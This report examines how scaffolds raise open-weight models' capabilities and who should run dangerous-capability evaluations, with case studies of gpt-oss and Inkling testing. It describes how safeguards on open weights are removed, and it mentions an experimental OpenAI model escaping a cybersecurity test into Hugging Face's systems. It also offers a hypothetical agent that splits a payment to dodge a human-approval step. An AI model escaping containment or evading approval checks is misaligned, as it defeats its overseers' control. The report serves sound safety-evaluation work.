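# Who should run safety evaluations when open-weight models are used in scaffolds their developers never tested

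## Open weights, scaffolds and the actors who could test them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. There are often many billions of them. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Some of these models need specialised hardware and others fit on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send their requests there. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is imprecise because the training data and code usually stay private.

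A model's weights need software, called a scaffold or harness, to feed them text, collect the output and act on it. A scaffold may be as simple as a chat window, or it may let the model browse the web, run programs and work for hours. Developers who test their models for dangerous abilities before publishing them do so in scaffolds they choose, and the people who download the weights then put them into different ones. A model that failed a dangerous task in the developer's test may succeed in a better scaffold, and by then the developer cannot recall the weights. Who should run the tests that would catch this is unsettled in both AI safety and law.

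### One set of weights, used twice

A small letting agency might download an open-weight model and at first use it in a chat box on its website. When a tenant types that the boiler has lost pressure, the software passes the message to the model and displays the model's reply about the filling valve. This software can only show text, so nothing else can happen.

A few months later the agency installs an agent product that uses the same file of weights. The product starts each request with a list of tools the model can use: search the inbox, look up a lease, book a tradesman, pay an invoice. When a tenant's email arrives, the model writes a line of text naming a tool and its inputs, such as a search for that tenant's lease. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which writes the next line. This repeats until the model signals that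 the job is finished or the software reaches a limit. By the end, the agency has booked and paid a plumber without any change to the weights.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this sort as a model plus a harness with six parts. At the letting agency, the observation interface determines which emails reach the model, the context manager selects what goes into its limited input, and the control loop determines when to call it again. The action interface holds the tools. A state store keeps notes from one email to the next, and a verification and governance layer might hold any payment above £200 until a person approves it. The model's developer may have had no say in these choices, which can affect how well the model performs. The designers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, substantially raised a model's test results by changing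 only the interface.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights by training it further. The agency might fine-tune on its old correspondence to get replies in the house style, and someone else might use the same technique to remove the model's refusals.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Evaluators set tasks that stand in for the harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many the model completes. The count depends heavily on elicitation, the technical work of drawing out a model's full capabilities through better prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computation or fine-tuning. Evaluators who do little of this work get a low score from a capable model. The elicitation gap is the difference between what they measured and what more skilled people can get the same weights to do.

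### From release to a running system

Several organisations stand between the developer and the tenant with the cold boiler, and many of them never deal with each other. The weight releaser trains the model and uploads the weights, often to Hugging Face, a public repository for model files. Other people convert, compress or retrain them and upload the results as new models. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's own copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and 1.38 million for a smaller converted copy from an outside group, ISTA-DASLab. Download counts are a crude measure of use, but many people evidently run copies made by others rather than the releaser's own file.

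A business without the hardware can rent it from companies such as Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, which run open models for customers. A scaffold builder supplies the agent software, as a commercial product or as free code like OpenHands. The letting agency is the deployer because it runs the model and scaffold together for a purpose and grants the permissions. One firm can fill several of these roles, and the legal definitions of provider and deployer do not match these roles exactly.

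| Actor | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight releaser | Training data, weights, its own test results | Everything before release; afterwards only later versions | The release itself; afterwards, new downloads from its own page |
| Modifier | Weights and its own added training data | The weights of its copy | Distribution of its copy from its own page |
| Repository | Uploaded files, download counts | Listings and access rules | Downloads from its site |
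| Hosting company | Weights, and requests that cross its servers | Filters, choice of versions | A customer's account |
| Scaffold builder | Weights, its own code and tools; users only if the product reports back | Prompts, tools, default permissions | Sales or updates of its product; very little once the code is free |
| Deployer | Its tools, logs and users | Permissions, human approval, often the scaffold and weights too | Its own system, at any time |
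| Outside evaluator | Published weights and any scaffold it can obtain or build | Its own test set-up | Nothing directly; it can warn |

Deployers ordinarily can't see a model's training data, and the developer who released it ordinarily can't see their users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A deployer who wants to know whether a model was trained on exploit code or virology papers therefore has to infer it from the model's behaviour. Once the weights are public, outside evaluators can run the model in any scaffold without asking permission, which they can't do with closed weights.

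### What a releaser gives up

A company that serves a model through its own interface handles every request to the model. It can filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, and replace the model with a corrected version for every customer. If someone's new scaffold makes the model dangerous, the company may notice and can act.

A developer that releases open weights cannot see or control how people use downloaded copies. It can ship content filters with the model, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable. AISI considers them useful mainly against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as parts that honest developers can build into products. Refusals trained into the weights are little more robust, since users can undo current methods in minutes with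 a few dozen training examples. A corrected version reaches only users who choose to install it.

Developers cannot recall open weights after release. They can halt downloads, which AISI thinks still slows the spread, and publish a safer replacement in the hope that people move to it. Some also sell access to a hosted version of their model and keep the usual controls there, though a customer they ban can still download the same weights. Staged release helps more, because offering the model through an interface or to a limited group first lets the developer watch what people build before publishing the weights. After publication, developers can still use a bad test result to warn defenders and inform the design of the next model.

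The same lack of control helps people who have good reasons to escape a developer's restrictions. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

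### How much people use open models, and how far behind they are

Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls existing measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise". Many published figures come from services that route requests to many models and count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. One such service, OpenRouter, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August were open-weight. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, open-weight models handled 56% of August's tokens, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

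OpenRouter's count excludes the large volume of use that goes through developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and machines people run for themselves. Lambert reports that Fireworks said in early November it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day through its customers' customised models. OpenRouter handles about 30 trillion a day across all its models, open and closed. Customisation matters as much as volume, because a customised model may differ from anything its original releaser tested.

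According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's summer survey, 1.5% of the site's model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The largest models, where dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear first, are thus a small group that a well-funded evaluator might be able to cover. Their small share of downloads offers little reassurance, because an attacker needs only one copy.

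Open models trail the best closed ones by several months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and the UK institute estimated in July that the lag in cyber capability was four to seven months.

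Open models lag further behind closed ones on some skills than on others. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a news account of Hugging Face's autumn survey, gives results from a software-engineering test that put every model in the same agent framework. Two open models solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%. The lag gives governments and defenders some warning, because a danger that appears first in a closed model will probably appear in a downloadable one later, but how much warning they get depends on the skill.

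### Capability, tendency and safeguards

"Safety testing" covers several kinds of measurement, and changing the scaffold affects them quite differently. Suppose an evaluator tests the letting agency's agent for payment fraud. A capability test measures whether the agent can divert money when someone instructs and helps it to do so. A propensity test checks for misconduct that nobody requested, such as splitting a plumber's bill that exceeds the agent's £200 limit into two payments to avoid the approval step. A safeguard test has the evaluator pose as a criminal, ask for help with a fraud, and record how much effort it takes to get past the refusal.

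In a capability test, one success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do it with that scaffold, budget and evaluator. Propensity depends on the situation. An agent without a payment tool cannot split a bill, so good conduct in a chat window is weak evidence of how it would behave with access to a company's bank account. Safeguard results transfer least well when a user intends to remove the safeguards. AISI therefore wants auditors to have full access to the weights and to measure capability after hostile fine-tuning, so that the result does not depend on refusals a user can remove.

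Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering harmful material from its training data. AISI, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that this was over ten times more effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. Because filtering limits the model's capability, it doesn't rely on refusals that a user could remove. It is less clear how much of the benefit remains when a scaffold includes a search tool, which may be able to give the model some of the missing facts.

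### The business, the hobbyist and the attacker

A duty to test is useful only if whoever holds it might carry it out. A careful business might, since it has customers, lawyers and logs, and can try an agent on dummy invoices before giving it the real account. But it often lacks the skill. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 18% named difficulty in evaluating or comparing models as a challenge, and 26% named security, privacy or compliance.

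The hobbyist means no harm and has no test budget. He picks a model from a list of popular ones, and someone may already have removed its safeguards. Hugging Face's trending models in October included a third-party version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with "Uncensored" in its name and 1.73 million downloads. He may connect the model to his email and files over a weekend. Warnings, safe defaults in the scaffold and automatic tests could affect how he uses the model, but a reporting duty probably would not.

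Attackers will never run safety tests or report their results, but they will do plenty of elicitation, trying one scaffold after another until something works. Rules for deployers do not constrain them. Protection against them has to come from what the releaser learned before publishing the model, or from an evaluator who finds a dangerous combination of model and scaffold early enough to warn the people it threatens.

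### The scaffolds nobody tested

Every evaluation uses some scaffold, even if it is only a prompt and a program that records the answer. The result applies to particular weights in a particular scaffold with a particular budget, so treating it as a fact about the weights alone is an inference. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". That seems right, though the view also suits a company that distributes models. It leaves open who should test the whole system when unrelated parties built its components.

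Some untested scaffolds already exist on release day, and the releaser could have tested them with additional resources. Others are private, so the releaser cannot obtain them. For those not yet written, it can only estimate how much they might add to the model's capabilities and allow a safety margin. This raises the question of who is responsible for the scaffolds an evaluation did not use. The releaser is the only party that can still withhold the weights, but it has to decide before most of the scaffolds exist. A scaffold builder is the first to know its own software but may not know who runs it. The deployer knows the tools and the users, but may be the attacker. A public or independent evaluator can test any combination it can assemble, including those no one else has a reason to try, but has no power of its own to stop their use.

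## How a scaffold raises what fixed weights can do

Changing the scaffold adds no knowledge to a model. The model that booked the letting agency's plumber had the same weights as when it had only chatted about filling valves. Results improve because a bare model, which reads one piece of text and writes another, fails at long tasks for reasons that often have little to do with a lack of knowledge. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) lists the ways small open-weight models on a laptop fail: they stop with files missing, repeat one action until the budget runs out, or report success without checking.

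Wang and Huang ran an open-weight model with about two billion parameters through 18 office, research and programming tasks in four scaffolds. It averaged 0.82 out of 1 in Mingbird, which they built, and 0.27 in the best of the other three. In those three, 53 of the 54 runs ended within two minutes, although each had a budget of at least ninety minutes, so the model had mostly given up on the tasks rather than tried them and failed. Wang and Huang also wrote the tasks, which is a reason to discount the size of the gap. But a second small model from another family showed the same pattern, scoring 0.78 in Mingbird and at best 0.24 elsewhere.

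### The failures each part repairs

A model without a scaffold gets no feedback until it has written its whole answer. If the agency asks it to get a boiler fixed, it may produce a sensible plan that depends on the plumber being free on Tuesday. In an act-and-observe loop like the one the agency installed, the model can check the calendar, find that Tuesday is full and try Wednesday. The standard version is ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning in text and calling a tool. On WebArena, which tests agents on errands in working copies of shopping, forum and software sites, Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 13.1% without a scaffold and 54.6% with the best one. The loop alone doesn't explain the whole gain, because the better systems add search and memory to it.

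Tools give a model facts it lacks and let it do things it cannot do with text alone. A model that misremembers a lease can look it up, and one that is poor at long division can run a program. The design of the tools matters too. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took a coding agent that could only type commands into a terminal and added separate tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files. These structured tools were one of the two additions that helped most consistently.

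A model keeps nothing between calls and can read only so much text in each one. Over a long job the oldest material drops out, so an agent told on Monday that a tenant will be away on Thursday may still book the plumber for that day. Scaffolds deal with this by saving notes and files, summarising earlier work, and retrieving what the model needs for the next step. But a scaffold can also leave out text the model needs. In one of Wang and Huang's tests, the scaffold showed the model only the last 2,500 characters of a program's output, and the three error messages it needed were about 4,600 characters from the end. The average score over three runs fell from 1.00 to 0.35, and the model wrote three plausible error messages that were not in the log. Hu and colleagues also found that compressing the context could make a coding agent perform worse.

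Splitting a task helps when a single conversation is too crowded to hold the plan, the work and the review. The scaffold calls the same weights several times, each with its own instructions and a fresh context, so that one call plans, another does the work and another looks for mistakes. Hu and colleagues got steady gains from helpers with narrow jobs, such as reviewing a finished submission, but general-purpose helpers for design or coding could lower the score. The model also has to be good enough to use the arrangement. Wang and Huang's two-billion-parameter model never triggered the part of Mingbird that hands out subtasks, because it never wrote a plan with separate items. By contrast, Moonshot's launch page for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 advertises up to 100 sub-agents working in parallel and finishing up to 4.5 times sooner, which is a gain in speed rather than accuracy.

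The same weights may also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a scaffold can try again if it has some way to tell which attempt worked. This is the job of a checker, which might use a set of tests for a piece of code or the bank balance for a payment. When the model signals that it has finished, Mingbird checks that the work exists, runs any tests that came with the task, and returns the task to the model if something is missing. Switching off most of these checks, with the model, prompt and tools unchanged, lowered the average score from 0.86 to 0.71 on 18 new tasks. Wang and Huang also added an instruction to verify the work to the task text for all four scaffolds, but this did not close the gap.

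Search with backtracking keeps several partial solutions, scores them, extends the promising ones and returns to an earlier one when those fail. This preserves good partial work without forcing the model to build on a bad start. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a scaffold of this kind for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The model writes the rule as a short program. The scaffold runs the program on the example pairs, marks the cells it got wrong and prompts the model to revise it. It chooses which earlier program to revise partly at random, favouring high scorers, and sometimes prompts the model to combine three of them. After at most 16 rounds, it submits the best two answers. By Imbue's own figures, this raised the open-weight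 Kimi K2.5's score on the public puzzles from 12.1% to 34.0%, at $2.67 a puzzle.

People designed most of these scaffolds by hand, though software can now search for good designs automatically.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker recognises success without error. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the model succeeds one time in five, its probability of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, but an evaluator who ran the task once would probably record a failure.

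Checking each step is worth even more in long tasks, because errors accumulate. If a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job with probability 0.9^10, about 35%. If the scaffold checks every step and allows one retry, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The job then succeeds with probability 0.99^10, about 90%, although the model's accuracy on each attempt is unchanged. Over a hundred steps, one retry per step gives only 37%, and it takes two to get back to 90%.

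Real retries help less than this when the failures have a common cause. If half the tasks in a test need a fact the model doesn't have, and it succeeds 40% of the time on the others, its average is again one in five. Ten attempts raise that to only about 50%, because the tasks that need the missing fact fail every time. A search tool might supply that fact.

Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a scaffold stops at the first answer its checker accepts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the scaffold's chance of ending with a right answer cannot exceed p / (p + (1 − p)f), however many attempts it makes. With p at 0.2 and f at 0.1, that ceiling is 71%, and ten attempts reach 69%, compared with 89% for a perfect checker. With f at 0.3, the ceiling drops to 45%. Imbue had this problem with its puzzles,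 where many programs reproduce the examples but fail on the new grid. Its scaffold therefore also scores programs on their simplicity and on a model's judgement of whether they will generalize.

Dangerous tasks differ in how easily an agent can check whether an attempt worked. An agent attacking a practice computer network usually finds out quickly whether it has got in, and trying again takes only more computation. Someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would have to do laboratory work to learn whether a model's instructions were right. That takes time and materials and risks discovery, so ten attempts may be impractical. Fraud and attacks on live systems fall somewhere between, because success is easy to recognise but a failure may alert the target. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the ARC-AGI tests, says that loops of this kind need a model that already knows the subject and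 a verifier or other source of feedback. Without easily obtained feedback, a scaffold can still look things up and organise the work, but it is much less able to turn an occasional success into a dependable one. Evaluators may therefore overestimate an agent if their practice task lets it consult an automatic marker and the real task has none.

### Starace's controlled comparison

Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from leaderboards, where entrants change several things at once. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled experiment, registering the hypotheses and design before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, and ran every combination of model and scaffold three times on each question. Of 6,255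 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

The five models were all closed: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (in ascending order of capability), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another gave the same model three roles: a planner that breaks the task down, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that accepts the answer or sends it back. The third had the model write a full plan without tools, then carry it out in a fresh context.

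The table shows the percentage of Level 2 runs that ended in a correct answer. It excludes 314 runs, all on Claude models, that a software fault spoiled.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
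| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus has the largest spread within one model, at 28 points, with the spoiled runs left out. Counting those runs as wrong answers would lower its best score to about 70% and its spread to 14 points. Leaving them out may inflate the scores of the two structured scaffolds, if harder questions were more likely to trigger the fault. Gemini's spread is 17 points either way, because the fault didn't affect any of its runs.

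Starace had predicted that some model would show a gap of at least ten points at Level 1, and Haiku's gap was 23 points even with the spoiled runs counted as wrong. The prediction that the three-role scaffold would beat ReAct on the harder questions held for the Claude models but not clearly for the other two. Starace also expected planning first to help with questions that come with documents, but it didn't.

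Starace's most important prediction for safety testing was that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. At Level 1, excluding the spoiled runs, the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, largely as predicted. At Level 2, they were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. A statistical test across all five models confirmed that scaffolds affect models differently, but not in the predicted direction.

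That result is weaker than it looks, because the ReAct scaffold had a web browser instead of the others' search tool and had no text editor. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools, and the Level 2 gap between them was 26 points for Haiku, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. In this cleaner comparison, the stronger Claude models did depend less on how the scaffold organised the work. But an evaluator also has to choose the tools, and one who tested Opus only in the standard ReAct set-up would have scored it at 56%.

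The structured scaffolds also recovered better from tool errors. Averaged over the models at Level 2, 38% of the ReAct runs that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer, compared with 57% of those with a rater and 51% of those with a plan. ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt, more than twice as many as either of the others, so its low scores were not due to making too few calls. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes throughout, so a separate planner may have helped more than it would in ordinary use.

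### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

Older results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with hidden tests, appear to support the prediction that failed in Starace's experiment. In Guo and colleagues' survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4 solves between 64.9% and 72.4% with openly available scaffolds. Opus 4.5 solves 76.8% with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

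The survey's comparisons often mix model versions, as in the 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 33.6% score appears to belong to a June 2024 version of the model, while other entries use the October version. Without that score, the range is only 49.0% to 53.6%. GPT-4o, at 23.2% to 38.8%, is a somewhat better example of an older model that depended heavily on its scaffold. Newer models now exceed 80% in the 100-line scaffold, which leaves little room for an elaborate one to improve the results.

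Hu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, each in a minimal scaffold and in OpenCode, a full coding product. On fixing reported bugs, OpenCode's advantage shrank as the models got stronger. On open-ended work, such as writing an entire program, OpenCode could help the stronger models more, because only they could make good use of its extra components. When the researchers added their own set of components to the minimal scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max gained 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 6.2 on open-ended tasks.

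Scaffold gains may shrink for stronger models largely because those models have nearly solved the tests. Imbue's puzzle scaffold added 27 points to Gemini 3 Flash's score and only 7 to that of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 88.1%, so those 7 points removed more than half of its failures. Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents do jobs through a command line, leaves more room for improvement. Guo and colleagues found that, of the 20 models with results there in at least three scaffolds, 14 had scores that varied by ten points or more across scaffolds. A developer therefore has no good reason to assume that its next model will gain less from other people's scaffolds than its last one did.

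No single scaffold is best for every model and task. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a set of scientific tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in OpenAI's Codex. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a GPT model improved with Codex on one kind of engineering work, but on another its best-of-three score fell from 0.72 to 0.48. The widest spread comes from a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), in which a single lightweight model's results differed by up to 44 points across six open-source scaffolds. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found, in a study of banking conduct, that scaffolds can also change how well a model follows rules. An evaluator who tests with one respectable scaffold may therefore get a result well below the model's best, and couldn't tell this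 from the score alone.

### When outsiders get more from a model than its developer

The best-documented case involves harmless puzzles. In late 2025 Poetiq, a small company, built a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro and entered it for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize verified that the scaffold raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Google's own enhanced system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at $77 a puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq thus beat the developer's more expensive system without access to the weights. Anyone with an open-weight model can attempt the same, as Imbue did with Kimi K2.5.

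There are similar gaps on Terminal-Bench. Guo and colleagues list Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.4% in Google's command-line agent and 80.2% in an outside one, TongAgents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in an outside scaffold. Entrants may have used different settings and budgets, and they can tune their scaffolds to the leaderboard, so these gaps probably overstate what outsiders would gain on unfamiliar work. Sometimes the developer's scaffold does better. GPT-5 scored 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 33.9% in a minimal outside scaffold.

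The evidence on hacking comes from a vendor's claims about its own product. In OpenAI's tests, published in August 2025, GPT-5 performed about as well as the company's earlier model o3 on practice hacking contests and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. About a week later, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported much stronger results from XBOW's security-testing product, which gives the model tools made for language models, runs several specialised agents under a coordinator and checks each reported weakness automatically. With GPT-5, the product passed 79% of XBOW's internal tests, up from 55% with a mixture of Claude and Gemini models, and broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

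The "doubling" in the title compares GPT-5 with earlier models in the same product, not GPT-5 with and without XBOW, so it doesn't measure how much the scaffold added. XBOW also had a product to sell. Irregular, a security firm that evaluated the model with OpenAI, judged it smarter than its predecessors but still not a dependable offensive tool. XBOW's figures do suggest that OpenAI's tests missed an improvement over earlier models that was clear in a different scaffold. OpenAI had allowed for this in its report on the model, which described the cyber results as likely "lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

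## What weight releasers test before publishing, and the margins they add

GPT-5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could have tightened access if XBOW's results had been alarming. A developer that publishes weights has to judge the risk before release, using tests that probably understate what the model can do. Careful developers therefore try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would, then consider how much they may have missed.

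### From a threat to a release decision

Testing starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who might cause harm, how, and with how much help from the model. In one scenario from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, an attacker breaks into an organisation with ordinary defences at far less cost than without advanced AI. Meta's evaluators first test the model on simple challenges, such as getting into a single vulnerable machine. If it does well, they move on to a network of several machines with standard defences.

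OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk, but it ran its most demanding tests on its open-weight model gpt-oss only for biology and hacking. It left out the third, AI that speeds up AI research, because it judged the model too far from the danger level for a little extra training to make much difference.

Next, the evaluators have to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, because anyone with the weights could remove that safeguard. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it would not answer them. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to be better at biology scored above the company's estimate of about 20% for human experts.

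Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards the "safety gap". They measured it on biochemical and cyber tasks for Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that it grew with model size. This is probably because larger models have much more dangerous knowledge to reveal once they stop refusing. A developer that tests its models only with safeguards in place will therefore underestimate the dangerous capabilities of its largest models the most.

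Once the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, the evaluators try to draw out its full capabilities. They give it tools, a scaffold and plenty of computation, and they may also train it further on the dangerous subject, which is known as worst-case fine-tuning. Meta has committed to this training before any open release. It has also promised to build a scaffold for the task, allow a large token budget, and have staff check the transcripts for easily fixed failures, since an outsider would fix them.

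The developer then compares the results with a danger threshold, often based on human experts' scores, and with the results of models people can already download. The company's own officials usually decide whether to release the model. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

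OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025 and described its tests of the larger one in unusual detail. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's training methods.

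For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist data while it used a web browser, then gave it four main tests. They compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They chose o3 because the company had already judged it to be below "High" capability. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

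| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
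| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

In the second row, gpt-oss fell short of the 80% that a group of experts scores by taking its most common answer, but it outdid most individual experts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a person with a doctorate needed only 63% on that test to reach the top fifth, and every model beat that.

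SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking contests. Its scaffold had a terminal, common security tools and a browser. On professional-level challenges, the trained model came within three points of o3, but its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough that it could be due to chance. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The browser made little difference, since the model did not use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%.

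They also looked for other ways to raise the score. Training the model on a stronger model's successful runs did not help, and having it propose several next steps and pick the best helped only slightly. None of the additional methods added more than four points. They fitted a curve to repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but so many failures would be hard to hide on a live system.

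The model's failures are less reassuring. It misjudged time limits, mishandled tools, guessed instead of continuing, and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues reasonably took these to be general weaknesses in agentic work that more training on hacking would not fix. But Wang and Huang's scaffold fixed similar failures in much smaller models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own scaffolds were basic, and that scaffolds which track progress and delegate to sub-agents had improved results in other studies. Extra training may provide some of the same gains as such a scaffold, but we can't tell how much from their experiment.

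OpenAI gave a draft and some unpublished details to outside reviewers from SecureBio and the independent evaluator METR, and to the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers had an hour to question the team and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. One of the urgent recommendations it declined was to run all the evaluations with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little further gain from running everything again.

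OpenAI warned that the hacking results were probably lower bounds, as it did for GPT-5's results that month. It still published the weights because it had concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of High and that the release would not significantly advance the biology capabilities of open models. The study is good evidence that a capable attacker could not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous by training alone, but weaker evidence about what the same attacker could have done with a few months of work on the scaffold.

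### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, followed a similar procedure in 2026 before publishing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test. Thinking Machines' own evaluations covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it; broader misuse, including by agents with tools; and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages.

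Four outside organisations had early access to the models. FAR.AI tried to draw out abilities related to weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's behaviour rules, and Handshake AI tested how the models treat vulnerable users. None found that the models would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. These versions performed about as well as existing open models, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

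This test is narrower than OpenAI's because Thinking Machines describes training the model only to be willing to do the dangerous tasks, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be good at them. A model that complies fully can still perform well below what a specialist could train it to do. Thinking Machines also gives its conclusions without scores, so readers cannot tell how close "comparable" was or how much a better scaffold would have to improve performance to change the conclusion.

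Thinking Machines went further in one respect by considering whether accepting images and sound, or being easy to customise, could make an existing danger easier to exploit, even if the models' peak ability was nothing new. Test scores don't measure this risk, because an attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that runs on cheaper hardware or is easy to train further.

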